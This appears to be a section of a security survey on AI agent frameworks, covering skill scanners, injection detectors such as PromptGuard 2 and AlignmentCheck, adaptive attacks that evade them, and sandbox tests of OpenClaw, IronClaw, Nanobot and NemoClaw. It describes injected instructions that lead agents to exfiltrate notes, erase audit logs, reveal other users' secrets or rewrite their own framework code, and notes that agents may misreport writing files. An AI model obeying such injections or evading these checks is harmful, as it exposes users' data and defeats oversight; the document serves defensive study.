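MalSkillBench did not include SkillSpector, but Alfred and Bob (2026) describe a small test of it in *Skills are the new npm install, so we scanned ours*, a 2 November post from the AI company Workloft. They ran SkillSpector on 107 skills, plugins and sets of configuration files, with its optional language model turned off.

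SkillSpector rated 276 findings high or critical, excluding 5,174 from a single rule that repeatedly matched third-party code packaged with two plugins. Alfred and Bob reviewed all 276 and found nothing malicious. Seven findings described real risks, such as two older skills that told the agent to read a credentials file directly. The other 269 were false alarms, some from documentation and test files and others from security tools that contained the patterns they were meant to block.

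They then planted 10 malicious skills and set the scanner to block anything with a high or critical finding. It blocked nine and missed a JavaScript file that sent private settings to an outside server, because its data-flow analysis did not cover JavaScript and it rated the file only medium. One of the nine was a plain-language request to steal data, which SkillSpector caught because the text named a particular file. Alfred and Bob expect that a reworded version would have passed.

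The same rule would have blocked 41 of their 107 harmless units, or 38%. SkillSpector's default verdict is based on an overall risk score instead, and would have let 4 of the 10 planted skills through.

Ten samples are too few for a precise detection rate. Nine of the 10 were detected, which gives a 95% confidence interval from about 55% to nearly 100%. Alfred and Bob also wrote the malicious samples, and a determined attacker might write ones that are harder to detect. The false-alarm result is more informative because it comes from files that a working team used or considered using.

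### Why most flags can be wrong

A scanner can detect nearly all malicious skills and still be wrong about most of the skills it flags. Suppose a marketplace has 10,000 skills, 100 of them malicious. A scanner detects 90% of the malicious skills and wrongly flags 30% of the harmless ones, which is within the range of the better scanners in MalSkillBench. It would flag 3,060 skills, of which 2,970 are harmless.

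| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 2,970 | 6,930 | 9,900 |
| Total | 3,060 | 6,940 | 10,000 |

About 3% of the flags (90 of 3,060) are correct, because there are so many more harmless skills that 30% of them far outnumber 90% of the malicious ones. If a reviewer needed five minutes for each flagged skill, checking them all would take 255 hours.

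A flagged skill is still about three times as likely to be malicious as a skill picked at random, and only about 0.14% of unflagged skills are malicious. The scanner is therefore a reasonable way to choose which skills to review first, but a poor basis for automatic blocking.

The share of a scanner's flags that are correct depends on how many of the scanned skills are malicious. On MalSkillBench, 80.5% of the flags from Sentry's full scanner were correct because about half of the benchmark's skills are malicious. The figure would be much lower on a real marketplace. If 12% of skills were malicious, as Koi found on 1 February, about 29% of the scanner's flags would be correct.

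A scanner with few false alarms suits automatic blocking better, even if it misses more. With VirusTotal's benchmark rates, the example marketplace would block about 22 malicious skills and 10 harmless ones. The other 78 malicious skills would get through, so ClawHub would still need a second check. It could use its three-level verdict to block clear cases and warn users about uncertain ones. But if a third of harmless skills carried a warning, users would probably learn to ignore the warnings.

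### When a clean scan no longer applies

A scan checks a skill's contents at one moment. The publisher can release a clean first version, wait for people to install it, and add malicious instructions in an update. Cisco's *Your Agent Trusts Things You Never Approved* warns that outsiders can also quietly compromise a skill's source repository in a later update. Many users copy skills directly from such repositories, which bypasses ClawHub's scans.

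ClawHub's daily rescans can catch a malicious update or an old skill that matches newly discovered malware, but blocking further downloads does not remove a skill from computers that already have it. Koi offers a skill that compares installed skills with Koi's list of known malicious ones. Koi later found malicious skills on ClawHub that posed as security scanners, so users need to be careful with scanning tools too.

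A skill's behavior can also change without any change to its files. The financial-advice skill that Unit 42 found downloaded a list of about 60 products from the publisher's website every time an agent used it. The publisher could change the recommendations for every user by editing that list. A scanner could detect the instruction to download the list but not later edits to the list, and those edits would not change the skill's hash.

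#### Binding the audit to the installed version

Tying the audit to the version that actually runs would close part of this gap. The marketplace would sign a record containing the skill's hash, the scanner's version and the verdict. OpenClaw would compute the hash of the user's copy at installation and again before loading the skill, and refuse to load it if the hash did not match the one in the record. OpenClaw already makes a similar check before it runs an approved script.

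ClawHub computes a skill's hash when it sends the skill to VirusTotal. OpenClaw's announcement describes using the hash to look up a verdict, not to check the copy on the user's computer.

With this check, a malicious update could not pass on the clean verdict of an earlier version. The check would also catch changes made during the download or by another program on the user's computer. It would not correct a wrong verdict or cover content that the skill downloads later. To limit the risk from later downloads, the marketplace could require publishers to include all instructions and scripts in the scanned package, and users could restrict the skill's connections with an outbound allowlist. Neither measure would work well for a skill that needs current information from the open web.

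Binding also slows down honest publishers, because every small correction, even an urgent security fix, needs a new scan before users can load it. Skills that users or agents edit locally would no longer match their audited version, so OpenClaw would have to rescan them on the user's computer or ask the user to approve the change.

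## Marking and detecting injected text

A scanner can inspect a skill before installation, but a web page or an email reaches the agent in the middle of a task. A framework can mark this outside content so that the model treats it as untrusted, or it can run a detector that looks for injections and blocks them.

Marking incoming text and scanning it with a detector are both meant to stop the model from obeying an injection. A detector that reviews the agent's planned actions limits what the model can do after it has obeyed one.

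### What the model receives when OpenClaw marks a page

In the example of the user who wants a summary of a web page, the fetching tool returns an article with a hidden passage in it. As of September 2026, OpenClaw wraps such content before it reaches the model. The model receives a block with these parts:

- a security notice about untrusted outside content
- an opening boundary marker
- a label that gives the source as external
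- the text of the page, including the hidden passage
- a closing boundary marker

This kind of notice usually instructs the model not to treat anything in the block as a command. Some input routes omit the notice. For example, files that arrive through one of OpenClaw's APIs get only the markers and the label.

With marking, the earlier formula for the model's next output becomes

*x₂* = LLM([*s*, *u*, *x₁*, *a* + *r₁* + *b*])

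where *r₁* is still the text of the page, *a* is the notice, the opening marker and the label, and *b* is the closing marker. Like any other label in the context, the wrapping depends on learned obedience. If *x₂* turns out to be a call to open the user's notes, the wrapping does nothing to stop that call. Mint Security, a consultancy that reviewed the code, nevertheless describes the wrapping as OpenClaw's primary defense against injection from external sources.

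OpenClaw does enforce one part of this process. Software that runs a model on the user's own hardware often joins the conversation into a single string, with special markers showing where each speaker's turn begins. If a web page contains the same characters, some of this software converts them into real markers, and part of the page can then pass for a system message. OpenClaw deletes the known markers of several model families, including Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Mistral. This works regardless of how susceptible the model is to injection, but it has no effect on a hidden passage written in plain English.

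Users can turn off the wrapping for Gmail notifications, other automatic triggers and scheduled jobs, though the maintainers advise doing so only for brief debugging. For stronger protection, they suggest having a separate agent without tools read the untrusted page and pass a summary to the main agent. Planted text could still survive in that summary.

### PromptGuard 2 and AlignmentCheck

LlamaFirewall, an open-source package from Meta, contains both kinds of detector. Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2025), in *LlamaFirewall*, describe how they work.

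PromptGuard 2 is a classifier that scores how closely a piece of text resembles an attack. The developer sets a threshold, and LlamaFirewall drops any page that scores above it. The classifier comes in two sizes, with 86 million and 22 million parameters, both far smaller than the model that runs an agent. On a data-center GPU, the larger takes about 92 milliseconds to check 512 tokens and the smaller about 19.

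The classifier looks for overt techniques, such as telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions, assigning it a new role or imitating the format of a system message. Meta deliberately narrowed its scope because the previous version, which was meant to flag any text that might divert an agent from its goal, raised too many false alarms. That version had no access to the user's request, and a sentence such as "forward this invoice to accounting" may be an attack or the legitimate purpose of an email, depending on the task.

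After each step, AlignmentCheck, which Meta calls experimental, gives a second language model the user's request, a record of the agent's earlier steps and the action the agent has just chosen. The second model judges whether that action pursues a goal the user did not set. Its instructions tell it to assume the action is fine if it is unsure.

Chennabasappa and colleagues include a recorded run in which a user asked an agent to visit two people's websites and send them feedback. The agent opened the first site, then went to a site the user had never mentioned. AlignmentCheck passed the first action and flagged the second. The two checks took about 0.9 and 1.5 seconds, a delay that adds up in a task with dozens of steps.

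In the web-page example, PromptGuard 2 could miss a hidden passage that reads like a polite administrative note. AlignmentCheck would probably flag the agent's attempt to open private notes when the user had asked only for a summary. The attack would be harder for AlignmentCheck to detect if the user had asked the agent to compare the page with her notes, because opening them would then be part of the task and only the later attempt to send them out would look suspicious.

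AlignmentCheck is itself a language model and can be manipulated by an injection. To reduce this risk, LlamaFirewall gives it the agent's reasoning and actions but not the raw tool output. An injection can still reach AlignmentCheck if the agent repeats it in its reasoning.

### Meta's AgentDojo results from 2025

AgentDojo is a benchmark of 97 realistic tasks in settings such as banking, travel and workplace chat, with injections planted in the tools' output. Chennabasappa and colleagues used it to test the two detectors separately and together.

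| Configuration | Attack success rate | Utility without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| No detector | 17.6% | 47.7% |
| PromptGuard 2 (86M) | 7.5% | 47.0% |
| AlignmentCheck with Llama 4 Maverick | 2.9% | 43.1% |
| Both | 1.75% | 42.7% |

Using PromptGuard 2 and AlignmentCheck together prevented about 90% of otherwise successful attacks, but agents also completed about a tenth fewer tasks. AlignmentCheck causes most of both effects. Adding PromptGuard 2 to AlignmentCheck lowers attack success by only 1.1 percentage points, but it has little effect on task completion and can discard an obvious attack before the agent reads it.

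AlignmentCheck's quality depends on the model behind it. With small models, such as Llama 3.1 8B, it still blocked attacks but also stopped so much legitimate work that utility collapsed. Matching the published results therefore requires running a large second model at every step.

These figures come from recorded runs of ten models, including GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The researchers applied the detectors to the recordings afterward, so the figures don't show what an agent would have done if a page had been withheld, or whether it would have found another way to finish the task. The scoring was also generous, since it counted a successful attack as prevented if a detector raised a flag at any point in the run. Every run used the same style of attack, a message presented as important instructions, and Chennabasappa and colleagues warn that PromptGuard 2 may not be enough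 against more varied attacks.

### What tests on newer models add

No published study appears to have repeated the combined LlamaFirewall test on 2026 models. Two studies from 2026 fill in parts of the picture.

Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, ran the same important-instructions attack on newer agents. Against Claude Haiku 4.5 with no added defense, it succeeded 0.3% of the time. A detector can hardly lower that rate, but its false alarms would still prevent some tasks from being completed. The attack remained effective on other models, and against Gemini 2.5 Flash it succeeded in more than a third of cases in every task category. How much a detector helps therefore depends heavily on which model it protects.

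Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested the detectors on tool output without running an agent. At a setting that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless outputs, the larger PromptGuard 2 caught 69.4% of the injections in AgentDojo and 57.9% in a second set built from τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service. This is respectable for a small classifier, but it leaves roughly a third or more of the attacks for the model to resist.

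Even a 1% false-alarm rate adds up, because the detector checks every output and a single false alarm can ruin a task. If an agent reads 20 harmless pages and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 18% (1 − 0.99²⁰).

### Mozilla.ai's test of open guardrail models

Developers choosing a detector can consult Mozilla.ai's November 2025 comparison, *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?* It tested freely available models on attacks from BIPIA, a benchmark of injections hidden in content such as emails and tables.

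PIGuard performed best overall, flagging 96% of the attacks in emails and 94% of those in tables. Another detector, Sentinel, caught 82% in emails but only 2% in tables. Three models caught nearly all the attacks but also flagged more than half of the harmless samples.

Mozilla.ai concluded that PIGuard was effective and permissive enough for harmless prompts, but the precision figures it published imply that PIGuard flagged about a quarter of the harmless samples. Those samples were ordinary prompts from another dataset, not clean emails and tables, so the test could not show how often PIGuard would block the harmless content an agent reads.

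Liu provides that missing measurement and explains PIGuard's high score. PIGuard's published training data contains 1,116 BIPIA inputs. These don't include the attack strings in Liu's BIPIA test set, but the test strings came from the same generator and were embedded in the same kinds of documents. PIGuard performed far worse on tool output from AgentDojo.

The table gives Liu's results for seven of the fifteen detectors. The three detection columns use a setting with 1% false alarms on the same benchmark. The last column uses each detector's default setting and counts a task as stopped if the detector flagged any of the task's harmless outputs.

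| Detector | AgentDojo attacks caught | τ-bench attacks caught | BIPIA attacks caught | Harmless AgentDojo tasks stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% | 0.0% |
| Wolf Defender | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% | 3.1% |
| Prismor | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% | 17.5% |
| PromptGuard 2 (86M) | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% | 2.1% |
| PromptGuard 2 (22M) | 60.9% | 60.8% | 31.7% | 0.0% |
| PIGuard | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% | 59.8% |
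| ProtectAI v2 | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% | 69.1% |

PIGuard flagged several outputs, including a banking tool's confirmation that it had updated a password. PIGuard gave this confirmation the maximum score of 1.00.

Liu's explanation is that detectors work on text whose form resembles their training data. PIGuard's training data included most of the attack instructions used in the τ-bench set, but as short prompts. Inside tool output, PIGuard caught 52.1% of the attacks that were in its training data and 55.8% of those that were not, so training on an attack's wording did not help. Horizon-Labs was trained on structured documents and tool responses with planted instructions. It performed best on both agent benchmarks, even though Liu's audit found no overlap between them and its training data.

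A detector's score on a public benchmark is therefore a poor predictor of how well it will work in a particular agent. False-alarm rates were more consistent across the two agent benchmarks, and a developer can easily measure them by running the detector on the agent's own harmless tool output.

#### Judging function calls

Mozilla.ai also tested whether two general-purpose judge models, FlowJudge and GLIDER, could tell correct function calls from faulty ones. The faults were mistakes such as a missing argument or an irrelevant tool, not the results of attacks. Both models did badly. On the F1 scale, which runs from 0 to 1 and accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, GLIDER scored 0.38 and FlowJudge 0.09. FlowJudge's score rose to 0.5 after it received three worked examples.

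The judge was also inconsistent. Across three runs with the same examples, its verdicts agreed only modestly more than by chance (a Cohen's kappa of about 0.26, where 1 is perfect agreement). It scored one correct call 1, then 2, then 1 again, with a different explanation each time.

This result shows that a developer cannot assume that every available judge model will make reliable decisions about an agent's tool calls. FlowJudge and GLIDER are both small, and neither was designed for function calls. The result doesn't refute AlignmentCheck, which checks for something different and works best with a much larger model.

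### Hooks and detectors in developer libraries

Developers who build their own agents often start from a library. The "guardrails" in its documentation are usually places to attach checks that the developer has to supply, though the word can suggest a ready-made defense.

LangChain lists blocking prompt injection among the common uses of its guardrails, but as of November 2026 its guide describes two built-in guardrails, a detector for personal information and a human approval step. Developers have to write anything else as middleware, which is code that runs at fixed points, such as before the agent starts or around a tool call.

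The personal-information detector looks for data such as email addresses and credit card numbers, so it would not recognize a hidden instruction. LangChain's default checks also excluded tool results, according to its documentation from May. Outside products can add the missing checks. NVIDIA's *Agent Middleware* describes a component that attaches the company's NeMo Guardrails to LangChain's hook and checks the input and output of every model call.

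The OpenAI Agents SDK, a library for building agents, follows the same pattern. OpenAI's *Guardrails*, in the March 2026 documentation for the JavaScript version, defines a guardrail as a function that returns a verdict. Its worked example detects requests for help with math homework rather than security threats.

Where the developer attaches the function matters a great deal:

- **Input guardrails** check the user's first message. In the web-page example that message is an innocent request for a summary, so even a perfect detector would find nothing there. By default these checks also run in parallel with the agent, which may have called tools before the verdict arrives.
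- **Tool guardrails** can check what a tool returns and replace it with a rejection message, which makes them the right place for an injection detector. But they cover only function tools that the developer defines. OpenAI's hosted tools and the built-in shell, computer-control and file-patching tools bypass them.
- **Output guardrails** check the final answer, by which time an injected agent may already have sent the notes.

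OpenAI also offers a separate Guardrails package, which developers have to install and configure. Its October 2025 documentation lists an example with prompt-injection detection and an integration with the Agents SDK. The package's default error handling is risky because a check that cannot run, such as when the configuration names a nonexistent model, is treated as passed and the request continues. OpenAI calls this default "fail-safe", but a security engineer would say that it fails open. A stricter mode raises an error instead.

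### Fixed and adapted attacks

Most results so far come from fixed attacks, which use the same text whatever defense is in place. A defense may score well against these attacks because it recognizes their texts or similar ones. If a detector blocks one wording, a real attacker can try others and keep whatever gets through.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defenses against attacks adapted to defeat them, using automated search and human attackers. In their original evaluations, most of the defenses had attack success rates near zero. The adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

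Marking performed badly against adapted attacks. The researchers tested Spotlighting, a published technique that, like OpenClaw's wrapper, uses delimiters and instructions to separate trusted text from outside text. On AgentDojo, fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against the marking techniques in the study, while adapted attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. The study did not test OpenClaw's wrapper, but the wrapper also relies on the model's training to follow instructions.

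Detectors did little better. Adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against PromptGuard, Protect AI's detector and Google's Model Armor, and 71% of the time against PIGuard. Many of the successful texts contained no obvious attempt to override the user's instructions, so a detector strict enough to catch them would also have flagged a lot of ordinary content.

The attackers in that study had large computing budgets, and the automated search against detectors had access to each detector's confidence score. Ma and colleagues tested a much more limited attacker, which learned only whether an attempt had worked and used a language model to revise the text over six rounds. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, this raised attack success against PIGuard from 0% to 28.0%, and against ProtectAI from 7.2% to 15.4%. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent, the figure for PIGuard rose only to 4.6%,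 so a model that resists injection still helps after the detector has failed.

PIGuard and ProtectAI also reduced the completion rate for harmless tasks by a quarter to a half on all five models in the study, including the newer GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-v4-Flash. A developer who installed PIGuard because it stopped every fixed attack would have had fewer harmless tasks completed and much weaker protection than that result suggested.

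Attack success also depended on how specific the user's request was. When the request spelled out the action and its details, adapted attacks got past PIGuard and succeeded in 17.3% of cases on GPT-4o-mini. The rate was 54.2% when the request left the choice of action to outside content, as in "do everything on my to-do list". An attacker can then add the harmful step as another item on the list, and the text doesn't have to look like an attack.

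Neither study tested AlignmentCheck. The closest evidence is for DRIFT, a defense that restricts the agent's actions and also uses a language model to judge whether instructions conflict with the user's task. Adapting the attacks raised their success rate against DRIFT from 2.6% to 6.4% on GPT-4o-mini. This was still well below the rates for the text filters, which suggests that checking actions is harder to evade than checking text. But because DRIFT also restricts actions, its rate isn't an estimate for AlignmentCheck.

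#### The case for an imperfect detector

Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors easy to deploy and useful against unsophisticated or opportunistic attackers, as one limited part of a broader defense.

Some attackers don't adapt their methods to defenses. On ClawHub, criminals were still using the false-prerequisite trick months after researchers had publicly described it. Someone who plants the same well-known injection on a thousand web pages may never test it against a particular detector, and a filter that removes the injection keeps it from reaching the model.

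However, adapting an attack to evade the detector may also take little effort. PromptGuard 2 is free to download, so an attacker can test wording against it in private and then use the successful version on every agent that relies on it. Almost anyone can have a language model revise an attack six times. The detector would therefore stop careless attackers but miss the ones most likely to have a plan for the stolen data.

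Both points can be true, and the decision then depends largely on how much the detector slows the agent and how many harmless tasks it stops. PromptGuard 2 adds a fraction of a second per check and, at its default setting, would have stopped about 2% of the harmless AgentDojo tasks in Liu's test. That is a reasonable tradeoff for blocking crude attacks. PIGuard would have stopped about 60% of the same tasks, and few users would keep an agent that failed so often.

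## Sixteen attacks on four open-source agents

When a detector misses an injection and the model obeys it, the framework's limits on the agent are the remaining protection. In May 2026, Pirch and colleagues tested those limits by running 16 attacks against OpenClaw, IronClaw, Nanobot and NemoClaw. All 16 attacks succeeded against OpenClaw, 11 against NemoClaw, and 7 each against IronClaw and Nanobot.

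The study assumes that an attacker can manipulate the model, and doesn't estimate how often injections achieve this. It measures how well the frameworks contain the attack afterwards. It also doesn't test whether the frameworks keep out malicious skills, because the attacks that use such skills start by installing them.

### The four designs

OpenClaw, tested in version 2026.4.15, has the broadest functionality. It runs as a user on the host computer and works through a shell and other tools.

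IronClaw, tested in version 0.24.0, gives up some features and compatibility for security. It runs tools in a WebAssembly sandbox. According to *IronClaw*, developer NEAR AI's project page (as of May 2026), a sandboxed tool needs explicit permission to make web requests, use secrets or call other tools. Pirch and colleagues consider the permission system coarse because it has only four permissions.

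Nanobot has a small core, with a main loop of fewer than 6,000 lines of Python. Most of its functions are in tools that use the same interface as third-party tools, so reviewers have less central code to check. Pirch and colleagues point out that a small core helps only if the code outside it also has fewer privileges. They tested a development snapshot, commit 7ce8f247, with an optional Linux-only sandbox.

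NVIDIA's NemoClaw runs an unmodified copy of OpenClaw in a container and adds a network filter. The container prevents the agent from changing system programs or its own configuration. NVIDIA leaves all application-level security to OpenClaw. The researchers tested version 0.0.19 with their own fix for a setup bug.

### Agents compared with operating systems

Pirch and colleagues chose the attacks by comparing agents with operating systems. On an ordinary computer, a user may be tricked into running a malicious program, but the kernel (the core of the operating system) still stops that program from reading another user's protected files. In the comparison, the language model corresponds to the user who can be tricked, tools and skills to programs and system calls, and the agent's memory, credentials and settings to files on disk.

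A conventional program can reach the disk or network only through a small set of system calls, which the kernel can check. An agent, by contrast, may be able to read the same file with a file tool, a shell command or a script, so a check on one route doesn't cover the others. A malicious skill can also replace a trusted tool with its own version.

Operating systems also isolate programs from each other. If a user runs two programs in sequence, the second receives only what the first explicitly passes on. When an agent calls two tools in sequence, they share the model's context, so the first tool's output can influence how the model uses the second. Pirch and colleagues found no deliberate isolation of this kind in any of the four agents. They suggest giving each tool call a context with only the data it needs.

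The comparison is weaker for prompt injection itself because a processor can block execution of anything in memory marked as data, but a language model has no reliable equivalent. Pirch and colleagues therefore want frameworks to track where text came from and to check tool calls outside the model.

### How the researchers ran the attacks

The researchers installed each agent in its own virtual machine and saved a snapshot after setup. Before every test they restored the snapshot, so one attack could not affect the next. In eleven attacks they sent the agent messages from an account with permission to contact it, and in the other five they installed a malicious skill. The main model was the open-weight Qwen3.5-122B-A10B.

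The researchers monitored the operating system instead of relying on the agents' replies, because an agent may claim to have written a file when it hasn't, or may write one and then delete it. They used eBPF, a Linux feature that can report events such as file writes and network connections from inside the kernel. They also had to follow the child processes and containers that the agents started, which a monitor attached only to the main process could miss.

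An attack counted as successful if it worked in at least one of three trials. This rule favors the attacker, but a recorded failure still doesn't prove that the agent was protected. An attack that works one time in five would fail all three trials about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 51%), assuming the trials are independent.

The researchers used the recommended default settings where possible, reasoning that a typical user would do the same and that security should not depend on expert configuration. They turned on Nanobot's optional sandbox because its documentation recommends it, but left OpenClaw's optional sandbox off. Part of the difference between the two agents' results therefore comes from these settings.

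### Results by attack group

The table shows how many attacks succeeded in each group. "N/A" marks attacks that the researchers could not meaningfully run, for example because the agent lacked the relevant feature.

| Attack group | Attacker's goals | OpenClaw | IronClaw | Nanobot | NemoClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware interface (2 attacks) | Run injected commands or newly downloaded code | 2 | 0 (1 N/A) | 2 | 2 |
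| Process isolation (5) | Read or alter data of other users or skills, falsify memory, list other users' accounts | 5 | 3 (2 N/A) | 3 | 5 |
| Sandboxing (5) | Change the framework's code or settings, read its system prompt or secrets | 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Network filtering (2) | Message a third party, fetch an arbitrary URL | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| System logging (2) | Erase records, evade the audit | 2 | 1 (1 N/A) | 0 (1 N/A) | 2 |
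| **Total successful** | | **16** | **7** | **7** | **11** |
| Failed | | 0 | 5 | 8 | 5 |
| Not applicable | | 0 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The same number of attacks succeeded against IronClaw and Nanobot, but Nanobot resisted eight and IronClaw only five. IronClaw's number of successful attacks is low partly because four attacks did not apply to it. A missing feature protects the user from attacks on that feature, but it isn't evidence that a control works.

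The two agents also had nearly opposite weaknesses. All four applicable skill attacks succeeded against Nanobot, but only three of the 11 attacks from a permitted correspondent did. IronClaw resisted the only skill attack that applied to it, but seven of the 11 correspondent attacks succeeded. IronClaw therefore looks like the better choice for someone who installs skills written by strangers, and Nanobot for someone who shares an agent with other people. This conclusion is tentative because IronClaw's result on skills comes from a single test.

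The totals also give every attack equal weight. In one attack on OpenClaw, the agent replaced parts of the framework's own code, which removed security measures once the agent restarted. The web-fetch attack succeeded if the agent opened an arbitrary URL, which many users want an agent to do.

### Why sandboxing made the largest difference

Sandboxing separates OpenClaw from the other three agents more clearly than anything else in the results. The researchers grouped together five attacks that a sandbox should stop. All five succeeded against OpenClaw, which had no sandbox, while only 2 of 15 succeeded against the three agents that had one. In the other groups, 23 of the 28 attacks that applied to those three agents succeeded. The contrast is partly a result of how the researchers defined the group, but it does show that these sandboxes mostly worked.

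NemoClaw provides the closest thing to a before-and-after comparison, because it runs OpenClaw inside its container. Five attacks that worked on OpenClaw failed on NemoClaw:

- changing the framework's code
- changing its configuration
- reading secrets from environment variables
- reading a secret file in the user's home folder
- fetching an arbitrary URL

The container's limits on files and credentials could explain the first four failures, and its network filter could explain the last. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the researchers contacted NemoClaw through Telegram and OpenClaw through Matrix, another messaging network.

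The other 11 attacks worked on both. One extracted the system prompt from a file, which Pirch and colleagues attribute to a minor mistake in the sandbox. A similarly small mistake left IronClaw's configuration open to changes. Many of the remaining attacks used data or functions that the agent could reach inside the container, so isolating the agent didn't stop them.

OpenClaw's own sandbox might also have blocked some of these attacks. According to OpenClaw's *The trust boundary*, as of September 2026, commands cannot switch to the host while the sandbox is active, so a secret in the user's home folder would normally be out of reach. The study did not test OpenClaw with the sandbox on, so its result of 16 out of 16 applies to OpenClaw with the sandbox off.

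### The two attacks that worked on every agent

All four agents revealed one user's data to another. In the test, one person gave the agent a secret and a second permitted person asked for it. The researchers call the attack very straightforward and were able to extract other users' entire sessions.

The cause is that the agents don't isolate their users from each other. A sandbox can keep an agent away from the rest of the computer and still contain every user's conversations. HKUDS's *nanobot*, the project page for the March 2026 release 0.1.4.post4, describes a setting that confines tools to the agent's workspace, but advises people who want isolated memory, sessions and skills to run separate instances with separate workspaces. Confining the agent to one workspace would therefore not separate two people who share it.

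OpenClaw's maintainers would probably reject this as a vulnerability, because they exclude reports that assume hostile users on one gateway. The risk remains for a family or team that has already put one agent in a group chat. A single user could also be affected, because an injected instruction in one conversation might retrieve private material from another.

Every agent also sent an unsolicited message to a third person's account. Pirch and colleagues note that the agents are built around replying to messages, yet nothing stopped the agents from starting a new conversation. NemoClaw's network filter didn't prevent this because it doesn't distinguish between recipients.

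The simplest check on recipients would let the agent reply only to the person who started the task and require it to ask before contacting anyone else. Users who want an agent to arrange meetings or answer customers would need exceptions, and an attacker could still use the agent to contact anyone those exceptions cover.

### Checklists and outcome tests

Pirch and colleagues first checked which of nine operating-system mechanisms each agent had, such as sandboxing, network filtering and logging. They then ran the attacks to test whether an attacker could reach a goal despite these controls.

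Seven attacks succeeded against IronClaw and seven against Nanobot, although IronClaw has many more documented security controls. For IronClaw, NEAR AI lists tool permissions, approved web destinations, leak detection, rate limits, several injection checks and an audit log. The security settings on HKUDS's March page for Nanobot include only two restrictions, a workspace limit for tools and an allowlist of senders.

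The table compares some of the mechanisms with the results of related attacks.

| Mechanism | Related attack | Result |
|---|---|---|
| IronClaw limits sandboxed tools to approved web destinations | Fetch an arbitrary URL | Succeeded |
| IronClaw limits sandboxed tools to files in the workspace | Read a secret in the user's home folder | Failed |
| IronClaw logs all tool executions | Erase content from the session log | Succeeded |
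| Nanobot has an optional sandbox | Change the framework's code or settings, or read its secrets | Failed |
| NemoClaw protects its configuration files | Turn off security settings | Failed |
| NemoClaw filters outgoing traffic | Message a third party | Succeeded |

Most of the mismatches occur because a control doesn't cover everything. For example, some IronClaw tools run outside its WebAssembly sandbox. The checklist entry on web destinations is accurate, but a user can't learn from it whether the agent can reach an attacker's website. The logging result is less clear because IronClaw's record of tool executions may be separate from the session log that the attack erased.

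Outcome tests can show that an attack failed, but not why. A control may have stopped it, the model may have refused, or the agent may have lacked a needed function. The researchers also tested only direct attacks, not longer chains that could reach the same goal another way. A checklist can reveal a gap that nobody has attacked yet, such as a log file that the agent has permission to overwrite.

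Pirch and colleagues argue that developers could improve security just by combining mechanisms that already exist in different agents. Ten of the 16 attacks failed against at least one of the four agents, so an agent with all of their strengths might stop those 10, which is a rough upper limit for this approach. The other six succeeded against every agent to which they applied.

### The gap in OpenClaw's audit

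OpenClaw fared worst even though it has a published threat model, some policy enforcement and a security audit command. The researchers blame its large feature set and immature code. They also report wide gaps between its documented security plans and what the software does.

The main example is the audit command, which OpenClaw recommends for verifying a hardened setup. The audit checks for risky settings and dangerous code, including calls to `eval`, a JavaScript function that runs text as a program. Malicious code can use `eval` to hide its purpose until it runs. In the tested version, the audit recognized an `eval` call only when its parentheses were on the same line, and missed every other valid way to write it.

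The audit still has some use despite the gap, because its checks for risky settings are separate. But a clean result is little evidence that an installed extension is safe.

The study describes the corresponding attack inconsistently. The main text describes an attempt to exploit weaknesses in how the audit works, while the appendix describes an instruction to delete the audit log. Both would be serious, but they need different fixes. A better code analyzer would address the first, and a log the agent can add to but not erase would address the second.

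### Results with other models

The researchers repeated the attacks on OpenClaw and IronClaw with three other models. The table gives the number of successful attacks, out of 16 for OpenClaw and 12 for IronClaw.

| Model | OpenClaw | IronClaw |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 16 | 7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9 | 7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11 | 7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 5 | 6 |

Pirch and colleagues conclude that the choice of model has a negligible effect on a substantial part of the attacks. That fits the IronClaw results well, but it understates the change in OpenClaw, where GPT-5.5 resisted 11 attacks that had worked with Qwen. OpenClaw's failure against every attack with Qwen was therefore partly due to the model.

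The numbers were lower with a different model because that model refused or failed to carry out more of the attacks, not because OpenClaw contained them better, since its controls were the same. To save money, the researchers also did not keep rewriting the attacks on OpenClaw until they worked, so a persistent attacker might have got further.

In the test most like the web-page example, the researchers asked the agent to read a file containing an instruction to run a command. With Qwen, the agent ran the command on OpenClaw, Nanobot and NemoClaw, but not on IronClaw. With each of the other three models, the attack failed on OpenClaw. A stronger model can evidently prevent some injections that the framework would not contain, though one test file is not nearly enough to estimate an injection rate.

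The cross-user attack on IronClaw shows how weak this protection can be. Gemini 2.5 Pro at first refused to reveal another user's secret, but revealed it after a simple prompt injection. GPT-5.5 resisted longer, but it still retrieved the secret and only redacted it in the reply. IronClaw therefore had not stopped the second user's request from reaching the first user's data.

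## SafeClawArena: attack success with and without hardening

Pirch and colleagues ran most of their attacks with a single model, so their results are limited evidence of how a framework's controls combine with different models. SafeClawArena, a larger benchmark from June 2026, covers three platforms and five models. Niu, Qu and colleagues (2026) ran the same 406 attack tasks on all 15 combinations of platform and model (*Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens*).

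On average, attacks succeeded 53.5% of the time on OpenClaw, 51.7% on NemoClaw and 34.9% on SeClaw, a variant of OpenClaw with added defenses. More than half of SeClaw's advantage comes from attacks that use malicious skills. For indirect prompt injection, SeClaw greatly lowered attack success with both GPT models but did not lower it with the Gemini or Claude models.

### How the benchmark works

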